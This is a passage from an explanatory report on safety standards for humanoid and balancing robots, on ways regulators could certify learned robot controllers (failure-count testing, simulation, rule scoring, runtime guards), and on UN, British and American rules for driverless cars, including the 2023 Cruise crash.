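| ISO 13482 | Personal-care robots | Does not cover industrial sites, and refers to wheelchair standards for stability |
| ANSI R15.08-1 | Industrial mobile robots in the US | Allows legged robots, but considers tipping only from heavy or badly placed loads |

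The IEEE study group formed in 2024 to work out what was missing. Its chair, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, said standards bodies used to wait until a robot was on the market, but humanoids were developing too fast for that (ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots Standards Needs* (2024)). More than 60 people took part, and the group published its findings in September 2025.

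The group declined to define "humanoid", because any definition based on looks would be too narrow or too broad to be useful. It recommends classifying all robots by what they can do, how they behave and where they work. This makes sense for falls, since a robot with a head and arms may be quite stable if it has a wide wheeled base, and a two-wheeled balancing robot can topple even though it looks nothing like a person.

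The group sees stability as the main obstacle to wider use. It proposes tests in which a robot is pushed while standing, walks over uneven ground, carries different weights, handles objects, is made to fall and passes things to a person. The group suggests that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on ways to measure performance and ISO on safety thresholds.

Appearance still matters for how people behave around a robot. The group collected 50 survey responses and 12 interviews, and the most common view in the survey was that a human-like body leads people to overestimate what a robot can do. Someone who thinks a robot has noticed them may walk too close. The survey collected opinions and did not measure behaviour, so it justifies running experiments more than writing a rule.

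### The standard that would fill the gap at work

The planned standard for factories and warehouses is ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs, wheels or something else. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It doesn't cover household robots or robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so a fully remote-controlled humanoid could fall outside it.

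Part 1 covers only the robot. Part 2 will cover its installation for a particular job, much as ISO 10218 separates the arm from the finished application. Part 2 matters because a crouch that is safe in an empty aisle may be dangerous beside a conveyor or at the top of a ramp.

In June 2026 Part 1 was a committee draft, which national standards bodies on the committee review before a wider vote. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around July 2028. Novanta, which has experts in the working group, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. Makers could then use either crouches or gantries, but an outcome such as "does not fall on people" still needs a numerical limit and a way to test it.

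### Robots among the public

ISO 13482 covers robots in homes, shops and care homes. Its 2014 edition requires makers to minimise instability that could make a robot overturn or fall, but it doesn't deal with robots that balance themselves. According to BSI, that edition covered the hazards of particular types of robot inadequately because there was little experience of service robots in real use when ISO published it.

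The revision began in November 2021 and produced a public draft in August 2024, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. By June 2026, the revision had reached the final approval stage. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a wider standard that covers both personal and commercial service robots and bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people.

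Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, objects that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement (*Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, IEEE Spectrum, 2026).

The objection about limits is the most serious. Two makers could both assess the risks and reach different conclusions about how hard a robot may fall near a toddler, and a buyer would have no common measure for comparing their robots. The objection about tests needs some qualification, because ISO (2020) published a separate technical report with test methods for ISO 13482, but that report is guidance and accompanies the 2014 edition. Governments normally handle enforcement, and they can give a standard legal force or punish the sale of unsafe products.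 Limits and tests would make their job much easier, since an inspector can enforce a number more readily than a general duty to assess risk.

### China's plans

China is preparing standards specifically for humanoids, on a much larger scale. In August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including standards for testing, components, uses and safety (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)). The public could comment until 23 September. The plan is a programme for writing standards, so a maker can't certify a robot against it.

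Some Chinese standards are further along. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator recently approved six standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings. That standard's "GB/T" prefix means it is recommended, so the law doesn't generally require makers to follow it.

On 2 December MIIT proposed writing nine mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design. MIIT's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), gives the public from 3 to 9 December to comment. No maker has to comply with the proposed standards yet.

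The ethics proposal has the most public detail. According to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, robots would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are on and have a single control to switch off their emotional mode. Users would have to agree before intimate contact. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier, which could also help with the accident records described earlier by letting investigators tell exactly which machine was involved. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft this standard.

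A rule about emotional attachment can reasonably apply to humanoids, since a human-like face and voice are part of the risk. "Humanoid" is a less suitable category for mechanical safety rules. MIIT's August plan defines humanoids partly by their human-like form, so standards that use this definition could miss a balancing robot of another shape.

China also has reasons not to insist on wheels. Wheeled robots can't reach around 30% of the inspection points in electrical substations, according to *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026), a Xinhua report on planned industry standards for humanoids in substations and appliance factories. 周 also calls the lack of standards a bottleneck for using humanoids in those workplaces. A government programme aims for regular use of humanoids in selected settings by the end of 2026, before any of the nine mandatory standards could realistically be ready.

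### Wait for consensus or set a rule now?

Waiting gives engineers time to find out which emergency stops work, and lets makers who know how their robots fail help write the rule. An early rule could easily require the wrong kind of stop. Requiring every emergency stop to cut the power would rule out the crouch, but if every robot had to crouch, some would kneel on a person who had already fallen beside them.

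But in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to begin leaving their enclosures within 18 months of October 2026, before ISO 25785-1 is due. That standard could also be late, since the revision of ISO 13482 has already taken nearly five years. Even when finished, it may not be binding. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked American policymakers to prefer voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks to binding regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). That would benefit both her company and less careful competitors.

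Regulators would probably do better to set some rules now and others later. They can require safe chargers, sound wiring and unique identifiers early, because engineers already know how to test them. They don't yet have the evidence to set a pass mark for balance. Until they do, they could require makers to keep people outside the fall zone, unless the makers can justify another approach, and to report every fall along with the hours worked and the conditions. This would protect people now and supply the data for setting a pass mark later. It would also slow the spread of robots that may be safe without barriers, which is a real drawback if those robots would take over dangerous work.

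### What makers can do in the meantime

In Europe, a maker can sell a balancing robot without a dedicated standard, but must show directly that the robot meets the Machinery Regulation. Le Fil Robotique reports that a September 2026 guide examined five relevant ISO texts and found that none had been published. Without a harmonised standard for walking humanoids, a maker gets no legal presumption that its solution to falling is good enough. If the crouch counts as a safety function and a learned controller performs it, the maker may also need a notified body.

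American makers can use R15.08-1 for the hazards it covers. Makers on both continents can also borrow methods from other standards, such as the one in ISO 13855 for calculating safe distances. Prather and Keller accept such borrowing as a temporary measure but warn against picking out convenient clauses, because each standard is based on assumptions about the whole machine.

Physical separation is still the easiest solution to defend. At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Agility's humanoid robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes from mobile robots to conveyors (MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026)). The deployment, which grew out of a trial in late 2023, shows that a balancing robot can do commercial work without a standard of its own. It is weak evidence about safety near people, because Agility has kept its deployed robots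 inside workcells.

Agility will have to provide that evidence for Digit 5. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports $300 million in orders for the robot, whose main attraction is that it needs no cage. Koetsier also points out that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. A customer deciding whether to take down the barriers would learn more from how many times Digit 5 has tried to kneel, how often it failed, and what it was carrying at the time.

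## How can a regulator approve behaviour that a robot has learned?

A record of how often Digit 5 failed to kneel would help a regulator as well as a customer, because an inspector can work out little about how a robot will behave by reading its learned software. In a conventional stop routine, an inspector can find the instruction that cuts the power when someone breaks a light beam, and check that nothing else in the program overrides it. A learned controller has no such instruction, and is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Even an inspector who has all of those numbers can't pick out the ones that make the robot stop for a person.

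For ordinary software, a stronger check than reading the code is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains one common method, which explores every possible run of a simplified model of the program and either confirms the requirement or produces a run that breaks it. A network that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs for this method. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels can take about 10³⁰ forms.

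Other methods handle whole ranges of inputs at once, but *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, finds that formal verification still scales badly and that many requirements have no mathematical form. For example, to prove that a robot never walks into a person, someone would first have to define which images contain a person. Engineers train networks largely because nobody can write that definition.

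A regulator can instead count failures in tests, score recorded behaviour against written rules, or require a guard that is simple enough to check.

### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

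(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A controller with a failure rate higher than 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what 95% confidence means here.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a controller has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for performance level d, takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 3.4 years with a hundred robots running continuously. A controller that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing, and one ten times safer has a 74% chance, so the maker needs a controller much safer than the limit. If the test plan allows one failure, the test takes about 4.7 million hours.

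Aircraft engineers faced this problem long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They conclude that testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

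Robotics research is far from these numbers. Most studies base their success rates on about 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). A robot that succeeds in all 40 trials could still have a failure rate of 7%.

A fleet of 10,000 robots would finish 3 million hours in under two weeks, but it would expose thousands of people to the risk while gathering the evidence. Responding to a similar suggestion about cars, Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the roads in large numbers is different from asking whether one already there has proved safe.

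### When the test doesn't match the job

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the software doesn't change and that observers notice every failure. Above all, it assumes that the test conditions match the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 hours on wet floors and almost never on dry ones. It would probably pass a test of 3 million hours on dry floors. In a warehouse where the floor is wet 1% of the time, it would fail about once in 100,000 hours, which is ten times the limit.

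Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. An update near the end of a 3.4-year test could therefore force the maker to restart the test, unless the maker can show that the change doesn't matter.

Strigini agrees that these assumptions are usually wrong, but still finds the calculation useful for exposing overconfident claims. He prefers to ask how much a test adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a controller is either good, with one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or bad, with one in 100,000 hours, and it runs for 300,000 hours without failing. If the engineers had good reason to put the chance of a bad controller at 10% before the test, that chance falls to 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, it falls only to 5%. Other evidence can therefore shorten the test, but a regulator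 has to examine where the starting figure came from, because the maker has an interest in choosing a low one.

### What simulation can add

Engineers can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, including situations too dangerous to stage with people. Simulation is especially good at finding faults, because one simulated collision may be enough to show engineers what to fix. A search that finds no collision is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because the simulator may have the wrong friction or lighting. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) also notes that simulators built from learned models are poor at predicting events missing from their training data.

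Badithela and colleagues correct for such errors by running some trials twice, once in reality and once in a matching simulation. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

real success rate ≈ simulated success rate + average (real result − simulated result)

If a robot succeeds in 90% of a large number of simulated trials, but does 10 percentage points worse in reality when the same trials are run both in simulation and in reality, the method estimates its real success rate at 80%. It also gives a range of uncertainty around this figure. In experiments on robots handling objects, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%, but it gave no reduction when simulation and reality differed too much.

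That saving would help a maker measure an ordinary success rate. It helps much less with rare accidents, because the correction comes from the real trials, and a few hundred of those will probably contain no accident. Even if the same saving applied to failures this rare, which the study did not test, the 3 million hours would fall only to about 2.25 million.

### Scoring a recorded run

A pass or fail result leaves out much of what happened during a test. Signal temporal logic is a way of writing rules about measurements over time so that a computer can score how well a robot kept to them. For the rule "always stay at least 0.5 m from a person", the computer subtracts 0.5 m from every measured distance and takes the lowest result as the score. If the distances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55 m, the differences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 m, so the robot passes with a margin of 0.05 m. A single measurement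 of 0.45 m would change the score to −0.05 m, which is a violation.

Rules can also allow a robot time to recover. Under the rule "if you come within 0.5 m, move away within two steps", the computer finds the greatest distance from each moment through the next two steps, then takes the smallest of those distances. A robot measured at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 m would pass by 0.2 m, although it would fail a stricter rule to always stay at least 0.5 m away by 0.2 m. Such rules let a regulator treat a robot that comes too close briefly differently from one that stays too close.

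The score depends on how often measurements are recorded. If they are a twentieth of a second apart, a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 0.05 m between them, so it could use up the whole margin in the first example before the next measurement.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) tested a procedure in which a regulator scores a controller without seeing inside it. The regulator writes the rules, collects recorded runs and calculates the average score, the worst score and the average severity of violations. It then weights the rules by importance and tells the designer where the controller needs to improve. The designer retrains the controller, and the regulator scores it again.

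The researchers played both roles. They used two controllers, each with three rules. One drove in the video game *Mario Kart*, and the other steered a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, around obstacles in simulation.

| Rule | Runs that passed before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Car returns to the track within 60 time steps | 8% | 99% |
| Car waits for a sharp turn to level out before accelerating | 87% | 95% |
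| Robot ends sharp turns within 50 time steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot reaches its goal within 800 time steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot moves away from an obstacle within 50 time steps | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. The paper gives 43.8, apparently because it counts the rise from 9% to 36% as 53 points.

These results show that a regulator can give a designer useful feedback from recorded behaviour alone. They are weaker evidence that the feedback caused the whole improvement, because the robot's first controller was deliberately undertrained and the researchers didn't compare the retrained controller with one that had just trained for longer. The worst cases also improved less than the averages. After retraining, the car failed to return to the track in only one run in 100, but the violation was as severe as before. In the real-world demonstration, the retrained TurtleBot3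 took a smoother path, though it turned more often than in simulation.

*ROVER* doesn't address how to choose test situations or find rare failures, so a regulator would need another method for both. The regulator would also need to keep some test situations secret, because otherwise a designer could train the controller to pass the known ones.

### Certifying the guard instead

A runtime guard lets the regulator approve a safety limit and the system that enforces it, instead of the whole controller. One way to write the limit is a barrier function, a formula that is positive when the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. For a minimum distance, the barrier function is the current distance d minus the minimum d_min. The guard lets this margin shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains. For a robot heading straight towards someone who is standing still, the rule becomes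 a speed limit:

v ≤ a(d − d_min)

The constant *a* sets how sharply the robot must slow down. If *a* is 1 per second and the minimum distance is 0.5 m, the robot may move at 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, and it must have stopped by 0.5 m. If the controller asks for 1.2 m/s at a distance of 1 m, the guard reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. A robot that always moves at the speed limit halves its remaining margin about every 0.7 seconds, so in theory the margin never reaches zero.

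The brakes must be able to slow the robot as quickly as the rule requires. Slowing along this curve requires a deceleration of *a* × *v*, or 1.5 metres per second squared at the 2 m mark. Doubling *a* would allow 3 metres per second there but require four times the deceleration. Reaction time also matters. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves at 1.2 metres per second, takes a quarter of a second to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. It travels 0.3 m before braking and 0.45 m while braking. With a safety margin of 0.2 m, it needs 0.95 m of clear space.

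An assessor can check such a guard without understanding the controller, because the formula has only a few inputs and the failure rate of the electronics can be calculated in the usual way. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a safety monitor for people and robots working together, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The proofs show that the monitor prevents unsafe actions from continuing and intervenes no more than necessary. They apply to the same definitions that the computer runs, which removes the risk that a programmer copies a proven design incorrectly. The paper demonstrates the monitor on an example assembly task and leaves physical robots for later work.

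*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that runs two independent channels on inexpensive processors and is intended to reach performance level d. A language model translates written safety regulations into checks that the system can run, so someone still has to confirm that the translation is right. Guards can also work with controllers that were not trained for safety. In a test reported in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), a safety layer stopped an air-hockey robot from hitting its surroundings without extra safety training.

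A rough calculation shows how much testing a guard could save. Suppose the controller would make a dangerous approach once in 100 hours. The guard's electronics fail once in a million hours, and a daily self-test finds the fault after an average of 12 hours. The guard is out of action for 12 millionths of the time, so a dangerous approach goes unguarded about once in 8 million hours. Showing that the controller makes fewer than one dangerous approach per 100 hours takes about 300 hours of testing without a dangerous approach. A controller that has to be safe without a guard would need about 3 million.

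### What a guard can miss

That calculation assumes that the guard detects everyone. If it misses one dangerous approach in 1,000, the robot makes an unguarded approach once in 100,000 hours, and the quality of the electronics hardly matters. Engineers can allow for a known measuring error by subtracting it from the distance, but that doesn't protect someone the sensor never detected. For example, suppose a robot's map is out of date or a pallet blocks its view. The controller proposes a shortcut, and the guard accepts it because the aisle appears clear. Giving the guard its own sensor would help, since a fault in the controller's camera would no longer affect both.

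People who move are harder to protect. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the guard has to subtract that speed from the limit. With the values used above, the robot may then approach only when it is more than 2.1 m away. At shorter distances it would have to retreat, which it can't do with a wall behind it. A guard can stop the robot by the time someone runs into it, but it can't always prevent contact. Assuming that everyone might run at the robot would be safer, but the robot would stop so often that customers might switch the guard off.

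Balancing robots weaken the argument further. If a humanoid can stay upright only by stepping towards a person, no movement satisfies both the distance limit and the balance limit. If the guard responds by making the robot kneel, and a learned controller performs the kneel, the guard depends on the kind of software it was supposed to make safe. If the guard intervenes once every 100 hours and one kneel in 1,000 fails, the robot would still fall once every 100,000 hours on average. Proving even that success rate would take about 3,000 kneels without a failure.

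A robot's response can also be wrong for the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a robotaxi in San Francisco that misread what was happening and dragged a pedestrian by pulling over when it should have stayed still.

Finally, many harms have nothing to do with distance. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia, hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaves a blanket on a heater. The robot could do all of these slowly and gently without coming too close to anyone, so a distance guard would allow every movement.

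### Proposals for robots run by general-purpose AI

These harms matter most for robots that run on general-purpose AI models and take instructions in ordinary language. Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for such robots, with industry standards as guidance until legislation is in place. Most technical proposals would not let the general-purpose model make the final safety decision. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) argues that industrial robots run by these models must work through certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops. *From bits to atoms* recommends physical limits in the hardware as a final backup to verified monitors.

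*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a separate guard. It proposes one gate that checks the robot's plan and another that checks each movement. The first might reject a plan to put a soft toy on a hot stove, and the second would prevent collisions as the robot moves. Assessors could verify the gates separately, and makers could update them without retraining the main model.

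An alternative is to train the model itself to behave safely. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves ordinary behaviour, but object that it leaves nothing to stop the robot from acting on a bad decision. Training data also contain few examples of catastrophes, so the model has little chance to learn from the worst cases.

Sinha and colleagues' own proposal has a similar weakness. They suggest that the guard for a robot with many uses may have to be a "safety generalist", able to recognise dangers across everything the robot can do. Such a guard would probably be another large AI model. The regulator would then have two networks to approve and would lose the main advantage of certifying a simple guard. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as judges can produce false information and be manipulated. A second model could still catch many mistakes, but it would help less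 if both models came from the same developer and tended to miss the same dangers.

Asking a person to approve doubtful plans avoids some of these problems. But Sinha and colleagues warn that asking too often can overwhelm operators and cause delays, and an overwhelmed operator may start approving everything.

The range of tasks a robot might do makes any certification difficult. Testing 1,000 household tasks separately for a failure rate below 1% would take 300,000 trials without a failure, and would still leave out unusual combinations of tasks. Sinha and colleagues want makers to build a safety case from simulations, real trials and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, then keep evaluating the robot after sale and give more weight to severe failures. This is more realistic than relying on a single test before sale, but it requires makers to report failures that could lead to their approval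 being withdrawn. *Safety in Embodied AI* adds that rules on audits and outside evaluation must be feasible for researchers and companies while still protecting users.

A regulator could make approval easier by approving a robot only for named tasks and places. For a wheeled robot that moves plastic totes, the main dangers are collisions and dropped loads, and a simple guard can handle many of the collisions. The maker could test how often the controller triggers the guard, score recorded runs against written rules and report the same figures once the robot is at work. Makers of general-purpose robots would object that these limits remove much of what they are selling. They have a point, but nobody yet has a simple guard for a robot that cooks and looks after children. A regulator could reasonably approve such a robot first for jobs such as folding laundry, where a mistake is unlikely to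 injure anyone.

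## What have driverless cars taught about approving autonomous machines?

Driverless taxis already operate under the kind of limited approval that might suit a laundry-folding robot. Each may drive itself only on particular streets, at particular speeds and in particular weather, or within similar limits. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. The driving software is as hard to inspect and test as a robot's learned controller, so regulators increasingly ask the maker to argue in writing that the car is safe, then check the argument and monitor the car on the road.

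### How a safety case works

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to support a claim about safety. It depends on assumptions, which are often the weakest part.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless taxi at 30 km/h on a street where parked vans can hide pedestrians until they are 12 m away. The company claims that the taxi will stop before hitting someone who steps out. It argues that the taxi needs less than 12 m to stop. As evidence, it has trials showing that the taxi reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the distance covered before braking plus the distance covered while braking:

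distance = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed (8.3 metres per second), t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The result is about 9.1 metres, which leaves almost 3 metres to spare.

The hidden assumption is that the road always has as much grip as the test track. On ice, the brakes might slow the taxi at only 3 metres per second squared, so it would need 15.7 m to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. The case would fail even though the measurements were accurate and the arithmetic correct. The company could fix it by keeping the taxi off icy roads, or by making it detect ice and slow to 25 km/h. An assessor therefore has to check whether the evidence is genuine and also ask what would make the argument false.

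### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, even if a person must take over outside it.

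The maker must submit a safety case for the vehicle and run a safety management system, which is the company's processes for finding and controlling risks from development until long after sale. In the taxi example, this system should ensure that someone hears about a skid on ice, works out the cause and corrects the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the draft rules required regular audits of the system by both internal and independent external auditors.

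The maker must also show that its test environments are credible. A simulator that gives every road good grip would hide the taxi's problem, however many trials it ran. The rules call for simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, so that each can expose errors in the others.

After sale, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report serious safety events to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a data recorder, which Sidley says must resist tampering and produce data in standard formats. The maker must supply the information needed to interpret the data.

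A draft global regulation requires automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The systems must also be free from unreasonable risk. Sidley notes that the draft turned these aims into general duties, such as not causing collisions, and set no numerical limits. Two authorities could therefore disagree about whether a careful driver would have avoided the same near miss.

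### Why a driving test was not enough

The drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Union had already reasoned in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles that, because these systems are so complex, tests need support from documents in which the maker shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant situations.

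Testing driverless cars also poses the same problems as testing learned robot behaviour. Makers can tune their software to a known test, and catching rare failures takes too many hours of testing. A safety case lets the maker combine several kinds of evidence, and it can apply to cars with very different sensors and software.

Tests still have a role. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. If the system helped cause a collision during these tests or the maker's road tests, the maker would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. The drafters also kept conventional tests where they work well. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Screening for ADS vehicles* (2026), a UN working group approved a proposal to delete draft provisions that would have let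 makers use the safety case to prove a vehicle's stability.

### One set of requirements, two legal forms

Countries approve cars in different ways. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN therefore put the same basic requirements into two instruments.

The first, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals, so a maker doesn't have to repeat the whole process in each one. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote. But the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July gives them six months to object, and the regulation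 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. That period was still open in early December 2026, so the regulation was not yet in force.

The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It passed on 24 June without opposition, although Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This version is a template for national rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, explains that each member is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it. A country that decides it can't gives its reasons in writing. China has told the UN that it is basing a more detailed national regulation on the draft, while Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into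 its own law.

The common text makes it easier for a manufacturer to prepare one set of evidence for several markets. Agreeing on how to interpret the text will take longer, as the guidance document that explains the requirements is not due for possible adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### Old rules that assumed a driver

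Older rules assumed every vehicle had a driver, so a company could have an excellent safety case and still be unable to sell a car without a steering wheel. In 2022 the carmakers' association OICA advised the UN forum to look for such assumptions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Expert groups went through the regulations, and in June 2026 the forum amended about 90 of them. UN News says the changes clarify how each rule applies to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls.

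*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), from the US regulator NHTSA, describes plans to exempt automated vehicles without manual controls from rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosting. Another proposal deals with a tyre label that makers must put on the driver's side, because these vehicles have no driver's side. A rule on brakes needs more care, because a vehicle still has to stop even if nobody can press a pedal. NHTSA proposes to rewrite the warning-light requirements and test procedures while keeping the same level of braking performance.

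Such amendments remove an obstacle, but they are not evidence that the driving software is safe. They also show that old rules can mix requirements that protect people with ones that merely describe how machines used to work.

### Britain authorises, America exempts

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. A licensed operator must oversee any journey that doesn't need someone on board to take charge. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but still has duties such as insuring it. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

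Much of this system does not exist yet. Gardner wrote in July 2026 that the government still had to develop secondary legislation on approval, authorisation, licensing and monitoring (*UN automated driving regulation*). He expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements and the Act to add British duties. The country's first automated passenger trials were due later in 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

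The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. A maker whose car meets the existing vehicle standards can certify it without asking NHTSA to approve the driving software, though states can require permits to operate it. If the car fails one of those standards, for example because it has no manual controls, the maker needs an exemption. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

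Any conditions NHTSA attached to an exemption used to be fixed. Since June 2025, it has been able to grant the exemption with a separate operational authorisation, which it can change later. A company might start with slow vehicles in a small area, then ask to expand as the technology improves. This suits software that keeps changing much better than a single decision for the vehicle's whole life. But NHTSA gains this control only over vehicles that need an exemption, so a driverless taxi that keeps an unused steering wheel can avoid it.

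For other vehicles, NHTSA relies on finding problems after they occur. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes. From June to December 2025, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. By July 2026, its follow-up since the order's latest revision had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. That revision dropped the requirement to file a monthly report when there had been no crashes, which saves paperwork but makes it harder to tell whether a company had no crashes or failed to report them.

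In March 2026 NHTSA began work on a performance standard for automated driving. American law requires such standards to be objective, with tests a manufacturer can use to check its own compliance, so a duty to be free from "unreasonable risk" would be hard to write into one. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. It plans to take comments until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

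### What the Cruise crash showed about monitoring

The San Francisco robotaxi mentioned earlier belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 6 m while pulling over, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. A safety case that omitted this condition could have made the manoeuvre look like a protective measure. UN experts are still working on this kind of problem. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, sets out open questions about what an automated vehicle should do when it stops after a collision or fault.

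The crash also tested whether regulators could find out what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that connection problems had interfered in some meetings and the staff had not pointed out the dragging. The department received a full copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

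Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It had also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

Monitoring got a dangerous fault off the road within about three weeks, but only after someone had been badly hurt, and it depended on officials obtaining a recording held by the company. The UN rules on data recorders could make such evidence easier to get and interpret. Britain's Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable. The permit was probably a stronger incentive than the fines, because Cruise could not run its driverless business in California without it.

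### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

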